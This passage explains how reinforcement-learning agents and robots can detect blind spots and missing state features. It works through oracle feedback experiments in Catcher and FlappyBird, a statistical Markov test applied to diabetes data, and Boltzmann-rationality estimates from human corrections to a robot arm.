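Random sampling worked best because it covered the whole game evenly. It isn't realistic for a physical machine, since nobody can put a car in randomly chosen traffic situations and ask an expert about each one.

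The other kinds of feedback are biased towards situations that the demonstrator's or agent's policy leads to. A skilled player moves away from bad fruit early, so demonstrations rarely show what to do near it. The agent moves towards all fruit, so corrections cover more of the situations it will face. This advantage disappears with a strict oracle, which redirects the agent as soon as it departs from the best action.

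A classifier with a mediocre F1 score can still prevent a lot of damage. In FlappyBird, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent ask for help whenever the classifier flagged a state.

| Method | Reward, strict oracle | Steps with a question | Reward, lenient oracle | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |
| Corrections | −147.2 | 21% | −125.4 | 14% |
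| Demonstrations | −197.8 | 20% | −186.5 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151.2 | 25% | −373.5 | 5% |
| Never ask | −318.8 | 0% | −316.2 | 0% |

With a lenient oracle, an agent trained on corrections asked for help in 14% of steps and closed 58% of the reward gap between never asking and always asking. It still earned far less reward than an agent that always asked, so the classifier must have missed many situations where not asking reduced the reward.

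### Why better labels made the agent worse

Reviewed demonstrations replace each ambiguous mismatch with a correct verdict, but with a lenient oracle they led to a lower reward than never asking. In FlappyBird, the demonstrator started low, while the agent would have started higher. The oracle accepted the agent's choice because flying slightly too high at the start does little harm. The classifier therefore learned that the early states were safe, and the agent flew on without asking until it was dangerously high near a copper pipe. The classifier had no data about that situation because the demonstrator had never been in it.

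Without the review, the classifier wrongly treated the early mismatches as signs of danger. This made the agent ask the oracle early, and the oracle guided it along the safe route.

The simulated oracle's standard also contributes to the problem. The oracle accepts an action if the best possible play afterwards would lose little reward, but the agent then follows its own policy, which can't distinguish copper from steel. The oracle can therefore accept each step towards danger because an optimal player could still avoid it. This explains why the questions didn't help, but not why the agent did worse than one that never asked.

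### Repairing the feedback

In their 2020 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried to work around these biases. With corrections, the oracle steers the agent away before it reaches the worst situations, so those never receive labels. They therefore used the recorded data to estimate where the agent would have gone next, and copied each "unacceptable" label to those later states. This raised the reward in both games without letting the agent enter the dangerous states during data collection. Adding corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations also helped.

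With 50,000 labels in Catcher, the Dawid–Skene step was more accurate when the demonstrator was less skilful. It classified 48% of states correctly when the demonstrator always took the best action, and 93% when the demonstrator chose at random among acceptable actions. A perfect demonstrator always agrees with the agent on the left-hand side, where all the fruit is good, but sometimes disagrees with it in safe states on the right. The algorithm divides states into two groups, and with the perfect demonstrator it separated states with no disagreement from all the others, which put many safe states with the blind spots. The less skilful demonstrator occasionally disagrees with the agent everywhere, so the algorithm can identify blind spots by their much higher rate of disagreement.

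But the agent's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7 with the looser demonstrator. The algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were, which raised the threshold for asking, so the agent asked in 15% of steps instead of 29%. Results were better when a third of the labels came from perfect demonstrations, which were used to estimate the share of blind spots, than when all the labels came from looser ones.

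All of these oracles were programs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect real people to introduce more errors, partly because people react late and their corrections may be matched to the wrong action.

### Features the agent has learned to ignore

Sometimes the sensors record the missing feature, but the agent has learned to ignore it because it never mattered in training. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) look for such features in a person's demonstrations. They fit a simple model that predicts the person's actions from everything the sensors record. They then keep the features the agent already uses and remove the others one at a time if the prediction doesn't need them. Any extra features that remain are ones the person seems to respond to and the agent doesn't.

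In one driving game, the agent trained without ambulances, and the simulated person had never practised near large trucks. The system estimated both sets of blind spots and gave control to whichever driver seemed safer at each moment. The system did almost as well as a hand-off rule trained in the test environment with access to the true reward.

The game also showed why looking for anything new is a poor way to find blind spots. The trees were green in the simulator and red in the test environment. Without the step that selects features, the system treated red trees as a sign of danger and always left the driving to the person.

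If the person and the agent would act differently and none of the newly found features is present, the method attributes the difference to human error and counts the agent's action as safe. This is worrying because if a person brakes for something that no sensor records, the method would treat the braking as a mistake.

For language-model agents, Anthropic's test with separate copies of a model can similarly show whether an agent had the information it failed to use.

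### Values that never settle

An agent can also detect some missing features by itself, because merging situations makes its value estimates inconsistent. In the seven-position corridor, the value of an unambiguous position settles on one number if the robot always makes the best move, but the value of the merged position is pulled towards 2,048 when the robot is in position 2 and towards 4,000 when it is in position 5. Whitehead and Ballard's Lion algorithm used such inconsistencies to identify ambiguous views and avoid relying on them.

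Avoiding ambiguous views works only if the robot can find an unambiguous one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, Chrisman (1992) gives the example of a robot that can see only ahead but needs to know whether a battery charger is behind it to decide whether to back up. His approach adds a predictive model that tracks what the robot can't currently see.

Another response is to add a feature that separates the merged situations. Jodogne and Piater (2007), in *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies*, start with an agent that puts every camera image in a single class. The agent analyses the rewards it has earned to find classes that mix different situations, then splits each class using the visual detail that best separates those situations. It repeats this until it finds no more mixed classes. The approach adapts an earlier algorithm, U-Tree, to images.

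Early splits can prove useless later, so Jodogne and Piater also let the agent merge classes that behave alike. When no single detail of an image separates two situations, the agent can combine several details into a more distinctive pattern, but only if the images differ in some way.

Contradictory values are also hard to interpret when outcomes are random. If a fifth of fast passes bring a penalty of 10, the cause could be a pedestrian the car can't detect or just chance, and the penalties alone would look the same either way.

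### Testing whether the past still matters

If a state contains everything needed to predict what comes next, earlier observations don't improve the prediction. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a statistical test for recorded data. One of its examples is a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The player can listen before opening a door, but hears the tiger on the correct side only 70% of the time.

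Suppose the state contains only the latest sound, and that sound came from the left. The next sound then has a 58% probability of coming from the left. That probability changes if we also know the sound before the latest one.

| Previous sound | Latest sound | Chance that the tiger is on the left | Chance that the next sound is from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 84% | 64% |
| Right | Left | 50% | 50% |
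| Unknown | Left | 70% | 58% |

The older sound improves the prediction, so the latest sound isn't a complete state.

To detect missing state features in data, Shi and colleagues train two models that use the present observation, one to predict the next observation and the other to predict the previous one. They multiply the two models' errors and average the products. If the state is complete, the errors are unrelated and the average is close to zero. In the tiger example, a sound from the left counts as 1 and a sound from the right as 0. When the latest sound is from the left, both models predict 0.58, and the average product of their errors is about 0.034. The full test repeats the calculation on many transformed versions of the data to detect less obvious kinds of dependence as well.

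If a state fails the test, the procedure adds one more past step to it and tests again. If a longer state passes, this suggests that a memory of that length is enough. If the state keeps failing, the process probably depends on something hidden. In the tiger game, where no fixed number of past sounds makes the state complete, the test detected that the state was incomplete in well over half of the simulations in almost every setting, at a significance level of 10%. It became less sensitive as the memory grew. When the state included the tiger's true position, the test raised false alarms at about the expected rate.

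They also applied it to eight weeks of hourly data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state recorded blood glucose, carbohydrates and exercise, and the actions were insulin doses. The test rejected the state when it included one, two or three hours of data (p-values 0, 0 and 0.001). With four hours, the state passed at the chosen level of 1% but would have failed at 10% (p-value 0.068).

Policies learned with a four-hour memory had the best estimated value, −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour. But the values didn't worsen steadily beyond four hours, and an eight-hour memory did nearly as well, at −54.9. With only six patients, this is modest support for choosing four hours.

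A state can pass the test and still be incomplete. The puddle car passes if pedestrians turn up independently, because nothing in its past helps to predict them. A state can also fail because of a missing feature that doesn't matter. If a car's state included the colour of the nearest house, the state might fail because houses match on some streets and not on others, though no driving decision depends on how a street is painted. The test also assumes that whoever produced the data acted only on the recorded state, but doctors, for example, may act on symptoms that weren't recorded.

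### Corrections that no known reward explains

When a robot learns from people, their behaviour can reveal that the robot lacks a feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the Boltzmann-rational model to a person's choice of paths, where β measures how closely the choices follow the assumed costs. Most systems fix β, but this paper estimates it together with the costs. If β is low for every cost function the robot can represent, the robot probably lacks a feature that the person cares about.

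In an invented example, a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee has two hypotheses: the person cares only about speed, or only about keeping the cup away from a laptop. The arm can take three paths, and a path gets a penalty of 4 if it fails on whatever the person cares about and 0 otherwise. The table shows how likely each demonstration is under each hypothesis.

| Path the person demonstrates | Speed, β = 1 | Speed, β = 0.1 | Laptop, β = 1 | Laptop, β = 0.1 |
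|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, over the laptop | 96% | 43% | 2% | 29% |
| Slow, avoiding the laptop | 2% | 29% | 96% | 43% |
| Slow, over the laptop | 2% | 29% | 2% | 29% |

The third path fits both hypotheses equally badly, and it is about 16 times as likely with a low β as with a high one. The person may have chosen it to keep hot coffee away from her body, a consideration the robot doesn't represent. A system with β fixed at 1 would only compare the two hypotheses and would not detect that neither explains the path.

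Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. When they asked people to avoid a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right hypothesis. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low throughout.

From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot then concluded with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. This corresponds to the person in the table choosing the second path for a reason the robot can't represent. Other demonstrations went straight past the laptop, and combining all 12 lowered the robot's confidence. More varied demonstrations can therefore reveal that a feature is missing, provided the paths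 that avoid the body don't all avoid the laptop too.

Low confidence can also occur when no feature is missing. The robot represented distance from the table, but its formula favoured lowering the cup immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked like noise until the robot had several. Similarly, a driver who slows at a fifth of puddles may be responding to pedestrians the system can't detect, or may not care much whether they slow down.

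#### Learning from a push

People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. The robot then has to judge the push almost immediately, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They calculate the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the features the robot knows about, and compare it with the actual push:

estimated β ∝ 1 / (actual push² − smallest push²)

Suppose a push of strength 3 straight down would have brought the cup as close to the table as the person's actual push did. If she pushed with strength 3.2, the difference between the squared strengths is 1.24. If she pushed with strength 5, mostly sideways, the difference is 16 and the estimated β is about 13 times lower, so she was probably trying to change something else.

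The robot changes its reward less when a push is hard to explain. In a study with 12 participants, this method brought the robot's behaviour closer to the intended result when people corrected a feature it didn't know about, and made no significant difference when they corrected a known one. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes, but their ratings of whether the robot understood the task didn't differ significantly, which is reasonable because the method prevents wrong learning but doesn't teach the robot what the person meant. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in other settings the robot could stop and ask.

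### Features that only an outsider can find

No method that relies on the agent's records can detect a missing feature that correlates with nothing in them. If pedestrians appear independently of everything the puddle car records, the car passes the Markov test, its penalties look random, and a careful driver's slowing looks like noise. An imperfect correlation gives some protection. In the 2019 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a noisy sensor that detects 30% of ambulances, which would let the car hand over control only in those cases.

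An oracle who can see the pavement can still mark the puddle as a blind spot, but the classifier can't tell which passes are dangerous, so the car has to ask every time. If pedestrians are present on 20% of passes, a car that always slows has an average penalty of 1, and an oracle's answers would reduce this to 0.2. Asking is then worthwhile if each question adds a penalty of less than 0.8. If pedestrians are present on only 5% of passes, the car would otherwise always drive fast, for an average penalty of 0.5, and each question must add less than 0.45.

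The oracle must also be able to perceive what the agent can't. A supervisor who watches only the car's own camera feed will miss whatever the camera misses. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that the oracle can be another machine with different sensors, since a camera detects colour and a laser scanner measures shape.
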